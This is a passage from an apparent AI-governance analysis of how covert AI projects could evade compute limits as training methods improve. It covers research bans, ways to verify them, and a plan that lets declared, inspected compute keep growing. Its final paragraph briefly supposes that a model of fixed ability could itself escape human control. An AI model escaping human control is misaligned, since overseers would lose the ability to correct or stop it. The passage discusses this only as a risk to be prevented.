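The calculation above assumes that a small project gets the full benefit of each new method, which may be wrong. Many methods help large training runs more than small ones. In a hypothetical example from Davidson, a technique makes a run of 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP 1.1 times more efficient, but a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP four times more efficient. A project that shrinks its training run as methods improve would therefore benefit less and less from such techniques.

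The way companies probably measure progress could also exaggerate how much a smaller project would gain from new methods. In another of Davidson's made-up examples, a company trains a model with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP one year and a better one with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> the next. Matching the second model with the old methods would have taken 10<sup>26</sup>, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. But at the first year's scale, they might be only 2.5 times as efficient. Davidson thinks the difference is small when companies measure every few months. The difference could be much larger for a covert project with a hundredth of a leading company's compute.

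Patel and Han report results consistent with this. They think model research mattered mainly because it made very large runs possible, by keeping training stable and fitting it into the available memory, and less because it saved compute. A small covert project doesn't need much help with either stability or memory. They also suspect that carefully filtered data helps small models more than large ones, which would favour a covert project.

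Discovering a method can take much less compute than using it at full scale. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites Peter Barnett's analysis of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models of 2024. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, and Scher considers a group of chips that small effectively undetectable. But people in the industry report that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would still need bigger tests to learn which ideas work at larger scale.

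The slower rates in the table may therefore be the better guide for a project that shrinks a long way. Going from 100 MW to 10 MW in two years seems plausible, since both sizes are large by research standards. Assuming the same rate from 10 MW down to 100 kW would be much riskier.

### Methods that a hidden project never receives

A covert project also has to learn about new methods. This was easy when researchers published nearly everything, but leading companies now keep much of their work secret. Scher thinks that groups without access to it might be limited to what the open research community knows, perhaps several months behind the leaders. A six-month delay would hardly change the size or number of targets, but a project cut off from all outside research would have to make its own discoveries.

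An isolated project might improve its methods very slowly. If the leaders improved theirs threefold a year, an isolated project with a tenth of their chips would improve only about 1.2-fold a year, based on the AI Futures Project's estimate of a sixfold slowdown. At that rate, cutting a 100 MW requirement to 10 MW would take nearly 13 years, or between 7 and 17 years across the range of that estimate.

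Some newer evidence suggests that having few chips slows AI research less than previously thought. METR reported in November 2026 that AI had made research at Anthropic much faster. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) interprets this as additional AI labour roughly doubling the speed of research, without being held back by a shortage of chips for experiments. Davidson thinks this rules out the strongest claims that chips limit research, but not the possibility that they will do so later. Anthropic has far more chips than a covert project would, so a small project might reach that limit much sooner.

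Isolation is also hard to maintain. Scher notes that the most valuable secrets are often small pieces of knowledge, which are difficult to protect. A spy who memorised three or four of them could save a covert project years of work. Stealing methods is also safer than building a larger site because it adds nothing a satellite could photograph.

### Restricting research

Governments could try to slow the fall in compute needs. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban some research into more capable AI, along with research that makes the treaty harder to verify, which might include methods for training across many sites. They argue that without these bans, limits on chips would gradually lose their effect.

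Scher guesses that making such research illegal would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Scher calls this estimate speculative and says it depends on whether people expect to be caught. If a 90% cut slowed progress proportionally, the fall from 100 MW to 10 MW would take 21 years instead of 2.1. Progress would probably slow by less, because the remaining researchers would presumably concentrate on the most promising ideas.

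Verifying a research ban is harder than verifying a limit on chips because ideas, unlike running chips, don't give off detectable heat. Scher lists 28 measures that might help and groups them by what they target. At known AI companies, software could screen code for forbidden experiments, and resident auditors could watch the work. On monitored chips, inspectors could check whether a training run used unfamiliar methods. This check is especially useful against covert projects because it would stop one from testing ideas on a few hidden chips and then using a large declared data centre for the final run.

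Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be most effective against a wholly secret project. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people could contribute to leading AI research, which is a manageable number to watch, though estimates run from thousands to tens of millions depending on whom one includes. Inspectors could interview these people, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspectors to interview staff at chemical plants. The convention also permits surprise inspections that a government can't refuse, but no government has ever requested one.

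Automating AI research would remove much of this advantage. As long as a covert project needs rare human experts, any of them might reveal it. If AI systems can do the research, the project needs little more than chips and a copy of a capable model. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem in verifying a research ban, because they could run both the experiments and the AI researchers. A ban would slow the rate at which hidden sites can shrink, but verifying it would depend on finding such sites.

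In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a critic argued that restrictions on giant data centres could fail if researchers published a method efficient enough to run on modest hardware. The critic wanted security clearances for AI researchers, criminal penalties for spreading dangerous methods, and an exchange of American and Chinese officials between the two countries' laboratories. Plan A would instead require AI companies to make their ideas public.

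One of the scenario's authors replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks, but was open to stricter rules if there were enough political support. Another participant argued that if officials from both countries watched each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of any extremely efficient method, and each could secretly use it. Keeping a method from the public would therefore do little about covert government projects, which are likely to have the most chips.

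### When declared computing is far larger

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would respond to shrinking sites by making hidden projects matter less. It would slow the improvement of methods but let the declared, inspected stock of chips keep growing, because a covert project can obtain leaked methods but not the chips in a monitored building. If most progress comes from adding chips, a hidden project that can't add them falls further behind each year.

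In the scenario, the declared projects use about 100 million H100e for AI research in 2029, about 200 times what the hidden project has. If methods improved threefold a year and all the improvements leaked, the hidden project would need 4.8 years before it could train a model that required all of that compute in 2029. If the treaty limited the improvement to 1.5-fold a year, the hidden project would need 13 years. By then the declared projects would be well ahead, and presumably better able to defend against whatever the hidden one built.

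On this view, a government could leave a small hidden site standing while it gathered evidence, because the site couldn't overtake anyone in the meantime. A complete halt is much harder to enforce, whether by searching or by force, because even a small hidden project could soon take the lead.

But the declared chips would be dangerous if the agreement collapsed, as Forethought argues in its critique of the plan. Some participants in the *AI 2040* discussion would rather have governments do the opposite and tightly restrict the supply of chips, letting methods improve as fast as the limited supply allows. One of them thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios, and one of the scenario's authors called it competitive with Plan A. It would leave less computing power to seize, but a hidden stock of any given size would be a larger share of the total.

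A large lead by declared projects over hidden ones also protects only against dangers that depend on a hidden project being ahead. It would help if the fear is that a rival will dominate everyone else. It would help much less if a model of some fixed ability could let a small group make a biological weapon, or could itself escape human control. A hidden project would still reach that ability eventually, and the longer it took, the smaller the site it would need.
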